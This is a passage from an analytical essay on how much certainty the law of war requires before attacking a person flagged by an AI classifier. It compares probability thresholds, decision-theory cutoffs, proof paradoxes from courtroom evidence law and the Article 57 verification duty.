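Corn borrows a scale from American search law, where police need more information for a more serious intrusion. In Corn's version for targeting, the information required depends on how strongly the law presumes that the target is civilian and on how much harm a mistake would do.

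| Proposed target | Borrowed standard | What the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops, equipment or facilities, in an area with few civilians | Reasonable suspicion | Military instinct backed by some specific facts |
| A place or object presumed to be civilian | Probable cause | A fair probability that it has military significance |
| A person presumed to be civilian, in an area of active combat | Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not that the person is directly taking part in hostilities |
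| A person presumed to be civilian, outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing evidence | Information that rules out any other rational conclusion |

The lowest tier makes templated fire lawful. The highest tier addresses drone strikes on suspected members of al-Qaeda in countries such as Yemen, where a commander has no uniform or nearby battle to go on and must judge people by their habits. Two other scholars had proposed proof beyond reasonable doubt for these strikes. Corn thinks that standard is too vague and too closely tied to courtrooms, but still wants more than a bare probability, to limit mistakes and make the strikes more legitimate.

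The third tier matters most for the man whom the army's system scored at 87. If he were firing at soldiers, the evidence would be so overwhelming that they would hardly need a standard. Corn expects the tier to matter when an army claims that someone fights regularly and goes home in between, because the evidence is then a pattern of conduct. Phone and movement records are evidence of this kind. A preponderance standard would permit an attack on the man at his real chance of about 63%. It is also lower than the clear and convincing evidence that Texas needed to put Frank Addington in a hospital, a case that Corn discusses at length. Corn could reply that hesitation in combat gets people killed, but this is a weaker argument when the army has been collecting a man's phone records for months.

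Corn gives two reasons for demanding more information against a person than against a building. Civilians are less likely to join the fighting than civilian buildings are to acquire a military use, and killing a person is worse than destroying a thing. Only the second reason supports a higher threshold on a probability. A well-calibrated probability that a man is a fighter already reflects how rare fighters are among people like him, so raising the threshold because fighters are rare would count that rarity twice. Ross draws the same distinction in discussing the 18th-century Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria, who thought that serious crimes are rare and that courts should require more evidence to be convinced of them. It takes more evidence to believe that a lazy student came top in an exam, but that is no reason to mark the student's paper by a harsher standard. Corn's first reason makes sense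 only if the tiers measure the amount of evidence and not the resulting probability.

An army could easily program the tiers, with one threshold for each kind of target and place. But somebody must first decide which tier applies, and that is often uncertain. A blurred shape in an infrared image may be an army truck or a civilian one, and the required certainty depends on which it is. The tiers also don't account for the value of the individual target, so a senior commander and a part-time lookout in the same village would have the same threshold.

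### Haque's minimum

The law professor Adil Haque begins with a minimum standard. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his account, no attack is permissible without a reasonable belief that the person is a lawful target. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. A high score based on one poor source could meet the first of these two evidence requirements but not the second, so a classifier would again need two settings, as it would under the two-part standard that some American laws apply to dangerous people.

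Above the floor, the required certainty depends on the harm of killing a civilian and the danger of sparing a fighter. If soldiers cannot wait for better information, a reasonable belief might justify attacking a suspected insurgent leader. Attacking a suspected member of an armed group who does only minor administrative work might require near-certainty. Haque describes a soldier who sees three armed men. If the men pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. Reasonable confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and reasonable belief is enough if the number is much larger.

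The certainty Haque requires rises steeply as the target's value falls, on the moral principle that killing an innocent person is worse than sparing a dangerous person who may then kill an innocent person. Schmitt and Schauss object that this brings ideas from outside the law into it. But Haque's minimum of reasonable belief fits the *Galić* test, which also uses reasonable belief, better than their own proposal does.

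### Schmitt and Schauss's inequality

Schmitt and Schauss treat identification as a balance between military necessity and humanity. An attack on an uncertain target is lawful, in their account, when

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm).

The left side is the value of what the attacker wants to achieve, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. To achieve it, the attacker must have identified the target correctly, the weapon must work, and the death or damage must lead to the intended effect. An insurgent leader's death, for example, may do little if the group replaces leaders quickly. The right side is the value of the harm to civilians if the target turns out to be protected, multiplied by the probability of that harm. That probability is the probability of misidentification multiplied by the probability that the weapon works.

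A threshold follows if the other factors drop out. Let p be the probability that the target is a fighter, V the value of the intended effect and H the harm of a mistaken attack. Suppose that the weapon is equally likely to kill the person either way and that the death would certainly produce the effect. The chance of killing then appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p × V > (1 − p) × H.

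Rearranging gives

p > H / (H + V).

This has the same form as the cost formula, with H as the cost of acting wrongly and V as the cost of wrongly holding back. The difference lies in how Schmitt and Schauss use it. A legislature could settle the two costs in advance for a whole class of cases, but here V changes with every target. If H is 9, the cutoff moves as follows:

| Value of the intended effect (V) | Cutoff | Among people exactly at the cutoff |
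|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | One civilian for every nine fighters |
| 9 | 0.50 | One civilian for every fighter |
| 27 | 0.25 | Three civilians for every fighter |

For the man with a 63% chance of being a fighter, the inequality permits an attack once V exceeds about 5.3. The cutoff also depends on the other factors. If killing a leader has only an even chance of disrupting the enemy, the cutoff at V = 27 rises from 0.25 to 0.40. For buildings, the two chances of destruction may differ, since a concrete bunker might survive a bomb that would flatten a house. If the weapon is half as likely to destroy the bunker as the house, the cutoff at V = 9 rises from 0.50 to 0.67.

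Schmitt and Schauss offer their formulas as a way of thinking and warn against using them mechanically. They propose no threshold and think the value of an attack cannot be expressed mathematically. Many lawyers doubt that the judgement as a whole can be. This section therefore goes further than they do by using numbers. But they support the direction of the result, writing that disrupting enemy command may justify an attack despite a "significant likelihood" of misidentification.

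### Cutoffs below one half

At V = 27 the inequality permits an attack on someone who has a 25% chance of being a fighter, and so is three times as likely to be a civilian. The formula sets no minimum probability, so if V were 891, the cutoff would be 1%. The agreed ban on attacks based on speculation is a separate rule. It would presumably exclude an attack at 1%, but it doesn't clearly exclude one at 25%, because that estimate could rest on solid evidence.

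Such an attack is difficult to reconcile with the doubt rule. An attacker who thinks that a man is probably a civilian can't reasonably believe that he is a combatant, as *Galić* requires. Schmitt's earlier position seems to exclude such an attack too. His 2016 proposal with Hathaway and Lederman would have applied the presumption of civilian status wherever the preponderance of evidence points to that status, or wherever the officer is not "fairly confident" of the target.

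Schmitt and Schauss support their balance by analogy with the rule of proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify a large amount of expected harm to civilians. The analogy is weak because, as Corn explains, a commander reaches the proportionality test only after concluding that the target is lawful. The test then limits harm to bystanders, and does not permit aiming at a person who is probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss could answer that every attack on an uncertain target risks targeting a civilian, so the law must already accept some exchange between risk and advantage. That argument supports a cutoff below 100%, but not one below 50%.

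Haque's floor removes the problem. If a reasonable belief required a probability of at least 0.60, an illustrative figure, the three cutoffs in the table would become 0.90, 0.60 and 0.60. The threshold would still vary with the value of the target, but no target could be valuable enough to justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian.

A moving cutoff also gives the attacker a reason to exaggerate the value of an attack. Valuing the man's death at 6 instead of 5 can change whether an officer may attack him, and nobody can check either number. Delegates at the drafting conference made this objection to the proportionality rule, fearing that attackers could overcome any protection for civilians by claiming a large enough military advantage. The objection is stronger against the inequality, which would extend the same discretion to deciding whether a person is a target.

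### The same problem in criminal courts

The cost formula leads to similarly low standards in criminal trials. *Criminal proof* argues that a single standard for all crimes would be right only if convicting the innocent were worse than acquitting the guilty by the same factor for every crime, which would be a great coincidence. How bad a wrongful acquittal is depends on how likely offenders are to offend again, how much harm they would do and how well punishment deters others. Lillquist gives the example of terrorism. Because the law caps punishment, a person who kills thousands may face the same sentence as one who kills a few, but wrongly acquitting the first could be far more dangerous. The formula then gives a lower standard of proof for terrorism than for petty theft, and possibly one below the civil standard.

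Ross finds this perverse and proposes that a harsher punishment should raise the standard, but the danger of freeing a guilty person should not lower it. For example, Ross thinks that judges in a country that cuts off thieves' hands should demand stronger proof than judges in a country that fines them.

Ross argues that a court should be surer when the punishment is worse, because by convicting, the court tells the community that it may blame and punish the defendant. Ross compares this to a hiker who needs better evidence that a spotted mushroom is safe before eating it than before walking past it. An acquittal shows only that the evidence was too weak to blame the defendant for this crime. It gives no assurance about what the defendant will do next, so Ross thinks the risk of future crimes is irrelevant to the standard of proof.

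In the inequality, H would raise the cutoff and V would never lower it. But Ross's reason applies poorly to war. Soldiers attack fighters to stop what they may do next, without blaming or punishing them, so the danger of leaving a fighter alone is central to the decision. The link between acting and believing does carry over to war, and it supports a floor like Haque's.

Courts have also used few standards because nobody could write a new one for every trial. Ross notes that algorithms could make such tailoring possible but leaves open whether it would be desirable. A program could calculate a separate cutoff for each name on the army's list if someone supplied the values.

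### Two cutoffs and a band between them

The inequality covers two choices, attacking or holding back, but often there is a third, which is to wait and find out more. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Voss quotes, those who plan an attack must call for additional information even if there is "only slight doubt", and must order further reconnaissance if necessary.

Engineers who design classifiers call this a reject option. The computer scientist C. K. Chow analysed it in 1970 as a trade-off between the cases that a program gets wrong and the cases that it declines to decide. Suppose that a wrongful attack costs 20, wrongly sparing a fighter costs 1 and waiting costs 0.3. If p is again the probability that the person is a fighter, the expected costs are

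- 20 × (1 − p) for attacking,
- 1 × p for leaving the person alone,
- 0.3 for waiting.

Leaving the person alone has a lower expected loss than waiting when p is below 0.30. Attacking has a lower expected loss than waiting when 20 × (1 − p) is less than 0.3, which means p is above 0.985. Between these cutoffs, the army should keep looking. The man falls in this range whether p is 0.63 or 0.87. Without the option to wait, there would be one cutoff at 20/21, or about 0.952.

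Urgency enters the calculation through the cost of waiting:

| Cost of waiting | Leave alone below | Attack above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.985 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.970 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.955 |
| About 0.95 or more | 0.952 | 0.952 |

As waiting does more harm, the band in which the army should wait narrows and then disappears. The cutoff for attacking falls, but never below the one the army would use if it had to decide at once. With these values, urgency alone can justify only a small reduction in certainty, because the harm of a wrongful attack stays the same. To justify attacking at 60%, a commander has to claim that the target is far more valuable, not just that time is short.

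The two legal phrases about the size of the doubt fit on this scale. Slight doubt, in the ICRC's sense, obliges the commander to look for more information, while substantial doubt, in the British sense, bars the attack. When the doubt falls between the two, a commander may attack only if gathering more information is not feasible. The treaty can be stricter than the expected-loss calculation when time runs out. At 96%, the calculation then favours an attack, but someone who thought 4% enough to count as doubt under Article 50(1) would still have to spare the man.

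The calculation assumes a single value for the harm of waiting, which has to include the harm from any mistakes that remain likely afterwards. That value depends on what the new information can reveal. Voss explains that an image can't show what is inside a building and that video can miss what is outside the camera's field of view. A commander who is unsure whether a vehicle supports missiles or is a large civilian van could ask for a search for military radar signals from the same spot, since another photograph of the same quality would add little. Watching what the man does might help to clear or condemn him, but more of the same phone data probably wouldn't help much.

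### Varying the amount of human checking

Some designs use the system's confidence to decide how closely people examine a target. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff at the US Army War College propose one in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*. They expect a major war to produce thousands of targets a day. If analysts had to inspect every object the software detected in satellite images, a queue would form, and some targets would move or attack before anyone examined them.

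Their controller takes two inputs, the software's confidence in a detection and a dial on which the commander sets how much risk to accept. It sorts each into low, moderate and high, and nine rules assign each combination a level of human involvement. If both are low, people check the result of every step. If both are high, the software finds the target, selects a weapon and estimates the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and a person makes only the final decision to fire. At the moderate level, a person steps in when the software's confidence or its risk estimate fails a strict test.

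The controller uses fuzzy logic, which lets a value belong partly to two categories. A risk setting of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, so several rules apply at once and the controller averages their results. This avoids a jump in which a target at 79 gets a full inspection and one at 80 gets none. The controller must still convert the average into one of three levels of oversight, so the design only moves the hard cutoffs to a later stage.

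The commander's dial also combines considerations that the ICRC's guidance lists separately. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to accept more risk in open country than in a crowded city, and more when enemy forces are about to overrun friendly troops. If the troops are trapped in a city, the first consideration calls for accepting less risk and the second for accepting more, and a single setting cannot record how the commander weighed them.

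Lowrance and colleagues had not yet tested the controller. Its safety depends on high-confidence cases being the ones that least need checking. The army's system was overconfident for scores from 80 up to 95. If the controller treated those scores as high confidence, a commander who accepted more risk would remove most of the human checks from a group in which more than a third were civilians.

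## The case against expressing a legal standard as a number

The cost formula and the movable cutoff both treat a certainty standard as a minimum probability. Supporters of the third position think the standard instead describes the reasons a person must have before acting. They argue that someone can know a claim is 99% likely and still lack the reasons the law requires.

### Why American courts refuse a percentage

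In May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, a Chicago suburb, received an anonymous letter accusing a local couple, Sue and Lance Gates, of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Sue would drive to Florida and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with drugs in the trunk. Police confirmed that Lance took a flight and set off north by car the next morning. A judge issued a search warrant, and officers found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the trunk.

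The Illinois courts excluded the drugs from the trial. They read earlier rulings as requiring the police to show separately that an informant was honest and that the informant had a sound basis for the claims, and nobody knew who had written the letter. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court replaced this two-part test with a judge's common-sense decision, based on all the circumstances, about whether there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. The Court called probable cause a "fluid concept" and doubted that a precise number would help.

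The justices gave practical reasons. Tips vary too much for a single rule, and a tip's strength on one point can make up for its weakness on another. Police officers write warrant applications in a hurry, and some of the officials who grant them are not lawyers. None of this implies that probable cause isn't a probability, and the justices repeated an earlier remark that, "as the very name implies, we deal with probabilities".

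The U.S. Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) is harder to explain by probability alone. An officer stopped a speeding car at 3:16 a.m. and found $763 in the glove compartment and five small bags of cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the three men in the car would say who owned the money or the cocaine, so the officer arrested all three. Pringle, the front-seat passenger, confessed later that morning and said the other two had not known about the cocaine.

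If the officer had known only that exactly one of the three was guilty, each man's probability of guilt would have been 33%. The justices did not discuss that figure. They reasoned that three men in a small car with drugs and cash were probably in business together, so a reasonable officer could suspect any or all of them. They also held that a belief in someone's guilt must be "particularized" to that person. In an earlier case, *Ybarra v. Illinois*, police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them. The Court ruled that search unlawful because the officers had no grounds for suspecting that customer in particular. Under this rule, police presumably could not search every customer even if they knew that a third of them carried heroin, although each customer's probability of guilt would also be 33%.

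The law professor Orin Kerr defends the Court's refusal to give a number. A warrant application contains only the facts that the police chose to include. Kerr argues that a judge required to calculate a percentage would work from those facts and pay less attention to what was missing. The army's system has the same problem, because its score of 87 is based only on the phone and movement records it was given.

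The Court's approach fits classifiers less well in another respect. In *Florida v. Harris*, the drug-detection dog case, the Florida Supreme Court had required police to produce the dog's field record of hits and misses. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this requirement as a rigid checklist. For a classifier, however, such a record is most of what anyone can know about its reliability. In *Getting Beyond Intuition*, Goldberg (2013) accepts that a percentage would create "a false sense of precision" when an officer is weighing many different observations. But Goldberg thinks the advantages of vagueness largely disappear when police rely on a technique with a measurable error rate, such as a drug dog or face recognition, and would set a numerical minimum for those cases.

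### Gatecrashers, prisoners and buses

Philosophers have a deeper objection to numerical standards, based on imaginary cases known as the proof paradoxes. In each case, the probability is high enough for a verdict against the defendant, but the verdict still seems wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces these cases to L. Jonathan Cohen, Charles Nesson and Judith Jarvis Thomson.

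In Cohen's version, 1,000 people are watching a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so nobody can tell who climbed over the fence. If they sue a spectator chosen at random, there is a 50.1% probability that this person is a gatecrasher, which is enough on the balance of probabilities. They could sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

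The criminal version involves 100 prisoners in an exercise yard. Ninety-nine attack a guard and one takes no part, but no evidence shows which one. Each prisoner's probability of guilt is 99%, above the 91% threshold derived from Blackstone's ratio, so a court using that threshold would convict all 100 while knowing that one was innocent. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *Against Legal Probabilism*, quotes an 1824 objection by the English lawyer Thomas Starkie. Starkie wrote that accepting any finite probability as proof of guilt amounts to saying that, out of some number of accused people, an innocent one should be sacrificed so that the courts can punish the rest.

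Supporters of the cost formula can answer that every court system accepts convicting some innocent people, and that the prison yard example only makes this easier to see. Judges who convict only when they are 99% sure will still convict about one innocent person in every hundred such cases.

The comparison with eyewitnesses is harder to answer. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine a bus that causes harm in a town where the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. A court would normally refuse to hold the company liable on that figure alone. If instead a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the company, a court could find the company liable, although the risk of error would be the same.

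In Winthrop, Massachusetts, in 1941, a bus forced a driver named Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, but only one company, Rapid Transit, ran a bus line on that street. The state's highest court held that the "mathematical chances" in her favour were not enough. Courts have not been entirely consistent. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a Michigan court found the rental company Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* warns against treating the Hertz evidence as purely statistical just because it includes a percentage.

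A score of 87 resembles the rodeo evidence in that the officer learns from it only what share of people with similar scores are fighters. But unlike being at the rodeo, which is equally true of the people who paid and those who didn't, the score helps separate fighters from civilians, because fighters in the army's test were 15 times as likely as civilians to score from 80 up to 95.

The records used to produce the score determine whether it is evidence about the man himself. One system might rely on his age, sex and home district, and another on calls he made to a known commander just before ambushes. Both could give him 87 and be equally well calibrated. An officer who saw only the number could not tell which system had produced it, although most people would think that only the calls gave the army a reason to suspect him in particular.

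### What statistical evidence lacks

Enoch and colleagues explain the difference with a condition they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70% of the buses. The same distinction applies outside the law. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, but does know after checking the results in a newspaper, even if a possible misprint leaves the same chance of being wrong.

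For the man on the army's list, the test is whether he would probably have scored lower if he were not a fighter. A system that relied on his age and district would fail, because those would be the same either way. A system based on his calls would do better, unless he is a taxi driver who talks to commanders because he drives them around. The false positive rate doesn't settle this, because most civilians are very different from him. Analysts would have to check how many civilians with similar jobs, relatives and routes also score above 80.

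After developing this account, Enoch and colleagues argue that courts should not care about sensitivity for its own sake. They would not accept a less accurate legal system just because more of its verdicts amounted to knowledge. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by the same three, calls such a preference "knowledge-fetishism". Enoch and colleagues instead base the case for sensitivity on incentives. If a court will hold spectators liable based on a head count, an individual spectator gains almost nothing by paying. Insensitive evidence therefore weakens the motive to obey the law, as wrongful convictions do in economic models of deterrence. The argument applies directly to targeting, because if an army attacks men for their age and district, a man in that district can't make himself safer by staying out of the fighting.

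Michael Pardo, a law professor, prefers safety to sensitivity. Safety roughly means that the verdict could not easily have been wrong. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend sensitivity against Pardo but repeat their doubts about whether such theories should decide legal policy.

Smith's explanation relies on a notion of normality that doesn't depend on frequency. Evidence gives normic support to a claim if it would take a special explanation for the evidence to be true and the claim false. If a witness says that the bus was blue and it wasn't, there must be such an explanation, such as a lie or a hallucination. If the Blue Bus Company owns 90% of the buses and the bus belonged to someone else, no special explanation is needed, because 10% of the buses do. Smith proposes that a verdict should require normic support. Testimony can provide this support even when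 it makes a claim less probable than statistics that don't provide it.

Under this account, a score would almost never be enough by itself. The army's engineers expect more than a third of the people with scores from 80 up to 95 to be civilians, so they would not look for a special explanation each time one was. But once researchers have measured how often eyewitnesses make mistakes, they expect those mistakes too. If measuring a source's error rate made its errors normal, studying witnesses would make their testimony worthless as proof. Smith would have to say that each mistake by a witness still has its own explanation, which may also be true of a classifier's mistakes.

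The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a criminal conviction requires the court to know that the defendant is guilty, while a civil verdict requires it to know that the claim is probably true. Knowing something requires being able to rule out the relevant alternatives. In the prison yard case, one relevant alternative is that the defendant is the prisoner who took no part, and the 99% figure doesn't rule that out. By the same standard, an officer would have to ask what rules out the possibility that the man on the list is a civilian with unusual habits.

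### Weapons that act on knowledge

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies similar ideas to weapons that can select their own targets. On the traditional definition, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian if the soldier's belief is true and justified. In Devitt's example, a soldier decides that a person is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, is treating them. The soldier may be right but is not justified, because the charity also treats fighters. A tank crew that is fed false data by an enemy, by contrast, may have good reason to trust the data and may happen to reach a true belief, but the crew would have believed the same thing even if it were false.

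Devitt then compares three designs. One machine acts only when it knows, which suits narrow tasks such as shooting down missiles approaching a ship, as the Phalanx gun does. Another acts on probabilities, as a supply vehicle might when it plans a route around moving objects. A third, an armed drone, navigates on probabilities but switches to a stricter standard for attack decisions. Those decisions would require human input and control as well as what Devitt calls reflective knowledge, which is a true belief produced by a reliable skill, together with an understanding of how that belief came about.

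This design limits the role of probabilities in killing but does not remove numbers from the decision. Devitt recommends judging opaque programs by whether their methods are reliable, because even their developers often can't explain a particular output. Reliability is a success rate, so someone must still decide how high it has to be. Devitt expects people to demand far greater competence from a weapon than from a soldier in the same conditions, since thousands of copies could repeat the same error.

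### Comparing explanations

The law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think that courts compare explanations and do not measure probabilities. Under their theory of relative plausibility, a civil court decides which side's account better explains the evidence. A criminal court convicts only if there is a plausible account of guilt and no plausible account of innocence. The rodeo organisers would lose because a head count fits "he climbed the fence" and "he paid at the gate" equally well.

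Under this theory, a strict standard would let the officer approve an attack only if the man's records left no plausible civilian explanation. The records might mean that he helps to plan ambushes, or that he is a taxi driver whose customers include fighters. A score of 87 doesn't help the officer apply this standard, because it doesn't show which explanations the program's developers or analysts considered.

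The theory's weak point is the word "plausible". If it means "probable", the theory still relies on probabilities. If it means something else, a court may prefer an account that is less likely to be true. Suppose the claimant's story has a 30% chance of being true, the defendant's has 20%, and the remaining 50% belongs to possibilities neither side mentioned. The claimant has the better story and wins, although that story is probably false.

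The theories of sensitivity, normic support and knowledge also face an objection. *Critical Method for the Evaluation of Evidence* (2022) argues that much philosophical work of this kind misconceives legal systems, which are complex and adaptive rather than fixed sets of rules. If so, no single condition is likely to account for every case in which judges distrust statistics.

### When a claim has several parts

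The conjunction problem supports Allen and Pardo more directly. A claimant usually has to prove several elements. Ross explains that in a negligence case these include that the defendant owed a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. If a case has two disputed elements and the claimant proves each to a probability of 0.7, each passes the civil threshold of 0.5. But if the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the claimant wins a case that is more likely than not to be unfounded. Each additional uncertain element lowers this probability further.

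| Independent elements | Probability of the whole claim if each is 0.70 | What each needs for the whole to reach 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

The elements of a claim are often not independent. Proof that a driver was speeding, for example, also makes it more likely that the driver caused the crash. If two elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how they are related.

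A supporter of numerical thresholds can solve the problem by applying the threshold to the whole claim. But American judges usually tell juries to decide whether the claimant has proved each element, and applying the threshold to the whole claim would make claims with many elements much harder to win. In Allen and Pardo's theory, the jury doesn't multiply the probabilities of the elements because it compares one complete story with another, and the defendant's story may also have several uncertain parts.

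Developers of classifiers can't avoid the problem in this way if their system works in stages. Suppose the army needs to know that a phone belongs to the man, that its records are those of a fighter, and that he is the person now visible to a drone. If each stage has a threshold of 0.8 and he only just passes all three, the probability that all three conclusions are correct is about 0.51, assuming they are independent. A commander who learned that the man had passed an 80% test at every stage could easily think the overall probability was 80%.

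### Tribe's warning

Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, published the best-known attack on mathematics in the courtroom in 1971. He was partly answering Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley, who had proposed that experts teach jurors to use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Suppose that police find a palm print on a knife used in a murder, that one person in 1,000 has a matching print, and that a juror already thinks there is a 25% chance that the defendant left it. The odds that he left it are 1 to 3 before the match and about 333 to 1 afterwards, a probability of 99.7%. Tribe's main objection is that the jury must decide whether the defendant is guilty, and 99.7% is only the probability that he left the print. He may have handled the knife a week earlier, or someone may have framed him. If the juror thinks there is a one-in-five chance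 of such an innocent explanation, the probability of guilt is only about 80%. But nobody has measured that chance, and Tribe feared that jurors would give too much weight to the factor with a number and too little to those without one.

Tribe's two further objections concern what a trial expresses. Jurors who start with a numerical estimate of guilt have to make it before they have heard all the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. And if a jury convicts at 95%, the court is announcing that it will punish people despite a measured one-in-twenty doubt about their guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the dehumanising of trials among the criticisms that began with Tribe.

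The officer with the army's list is at real risk of overvaluing the measured factor. If nobody has estimated the chance that the man sold his phone last month or lends it to his brother, the officer can easily leave it out of the decision. That is a reason to estimate the missing chances too, or at least to list them beside the score, but it doesn't show that the standard itself can't be a probability. The objections about what a trial expresses are also weaker here, because an attack, unlike a conviction, is not a judgement of blame.

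### The commander's judgement

Lawyers make a similar complaint about numbers in the law of war, mostly when discussing proportionality, the rule against excessive harm to civilians. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce the proportionality judgement to a calculation. The law leaves that judgement to a commander, who must consider the particular situation and take moral responsibility for the result. Dorsey fears that commanders will gradually lose the ability to do this and will approve attacks that an algorithm appears to justify but the law forbids.

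Dorsey argues that armies began expressing legal standards as numbers long before they used AI. One example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which American forces used in Iraq and elsewhere. If an attack was expected to kill more civilians than the cutoff, reportedly 30 in some operations, the commander needed approval from a more senior officer. The cutoff was meant to trigger a closer review, not to mark the legal limit. But a commander who needs no further approval for up to 30 deaths may come to treat 30 as an allowance, even when the target is worth very little. The Pentagon had dropped the cutoff from its doctrine by 2018.

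Dorsey's argument is much stronger for proportionality than for identifying targets. A program can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage only if somebody first decides how many deaths a given advantage is worth. Whether a man belongs to an armed group is a question of fact, so a probability is at least the right kind of answer. Dorsey's concern that commanders will stop thinking for themselves applies to both tasks, but it is about how people use a number. It would also apply to a program that displayed the words "probable fighter".

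Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects numerical standards to spread anyway. Programmers need explicit parameters, so an army that uses AI has to define vague legal terms precisely. Vestner predicts that statistical certainty levels, set in advance by armies, will probably replace the test of a reasonable commander acting in good faith. Officers would then get used to these levels and apply them even without AI. If allies agreed on common figures, the law would become more definite, although some states may prefer to keep it vague to preserve their freedom of action.

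Vestner thinks that armies can easily quantify doubt under Additional Protocol I, because doubt is closely linked to uncertainty. An army might decide that there is no doubt once it is 80% certain that a person is not a civilian. The level could vary with the situation but should never fall below 50%, since an attacker would then be more uncertain than certain. This floor would rule out the lowest cutoffs that Schmitt and Schauss's inequality allows. But the proof paradoxes are a reason to question the link between uncertainty and doubt. If 80 of the 100 men in a village are fighters and nothing distinguishes them from the others, an army can be 80% certain that any given man is a fighter without having evidence specific to him. Under Vestner's example, the army could attack all 100.

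### The replies

Supporters of numerical standards have a strong counterexample in DNA evidence. Krauss (2022) argues in *Statistical Evidence* that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Courts have convicted people on little more than a DNA match, whose strength is a statistic about how rare a profile is. In 1995, an English jury convicted Denis Adams of rape on a match that the prosecution put at one in 200 million, although the victim had failed to pick him out at an identification parade and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because of how the first judge had explained the statistics, and the second jury also convicted him.

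DNA evidence is harder for some of the theories to accommodate than for others. It is sensitive, because the test would almost certainly not have matched Adams if he had not been the source. It is awkward for Smith, because a coincidental match at a known rate seems to need no special explanation. Smith accepts that the normic standard may have consequences for current practice. Moss, Allen and Pardo can point to *R v Watters*, a burglary case from 2000 in which the possibility that a brother was the source mattered more than the size of the number. The same appeal court quashed a conviction based on a match of one in 86 million, because the police had not ruled out the defendant's brothers, each of whom had a one-in-267 chance of matching as well.

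The army's score is much weaker evidence than a DNA match. A DNA profile found in one person in 200 million would produce 0.3 coincidental matches on average among 60 million unrelated people. The army's threshold of 80 produces 27 false matches among only 900 civilians.

The more general reply is that nobody can avoid a cutoff. Ross points out that almost any account of proof has sharp boundaries. Even if jurors think only in words, a small difference in the evidence or in their state of mind will sometimes turn a reasonable doubt into an unreasonable one. A probability threshold makes the boundary explicit. Words also conceal disagreement, as with the mock jurors and judges who differed over "reasonable doubt". Nobody can criticise a cutoff they can't see, and Pringle's lawyers could not argue about whether 33% was enough because the Court never said what probability would be.

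A defender of the third position can accept that there is always a boundary but deny that it lies on a scale of probability. A juror who convicts on testimony when guilt is 95% likely, and acquits in the prison yard case when it is 99% likely, has no single probability cutoff but isn't necessarily confused. The juror is applying two requirements, one for how likely guilt is and one for the kind of evidence that supports it.

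A classifier that compares a score with a threshold gives two people with the same score the same result, even if different records produced their scores. The army could separately require evidence of the person's own conduct, for example by removing the conduct records, recalculating the score, and refusing to nominate anyone whose score stays above the threshold. This check would stop the system from nominating a man for his age and district alone, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

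## The case for applying the standard to the whole method

Supporters of the fourth position treat a score as one piece of evidence among several, and they would not apply a legal standard to it alone, just as they would not apply one to a single photograph or witness. In their view the standard applies to everything an organisation does to reach its decisions, including its choice of data, its program, its threshold and the people who check the results. An officer may act on the result if those steps together are reliable enough, but not otherwise, however high the score.

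American courts already judge expert testimony partly by the method behind it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge decides whether an expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. The jury then weighs the expert's opinion with the other evidence. Israel has made a similar argument about military software. Wolf (2025) notes in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that Israel answered press reports about its systems by pointing to the wider targeting process, in which officers verify targets as they would without AI.

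### Article 57, stage by stage

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign took this to mean that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence. The duty therefore covers how an army works in general, unlike the doubt rule, which applies to a single decision about one person.

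Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where a mistake could cause a civilian to be attacked instead of a target. For example, an army might gather careful evidence that a factory makes weapons, then order its pilots to bomb from so high that they can't tell it from similar civilian factories. If the duty ended once the army had judged the factory correctly, the pilots could lawfully bomb the wrong one through carelessness.

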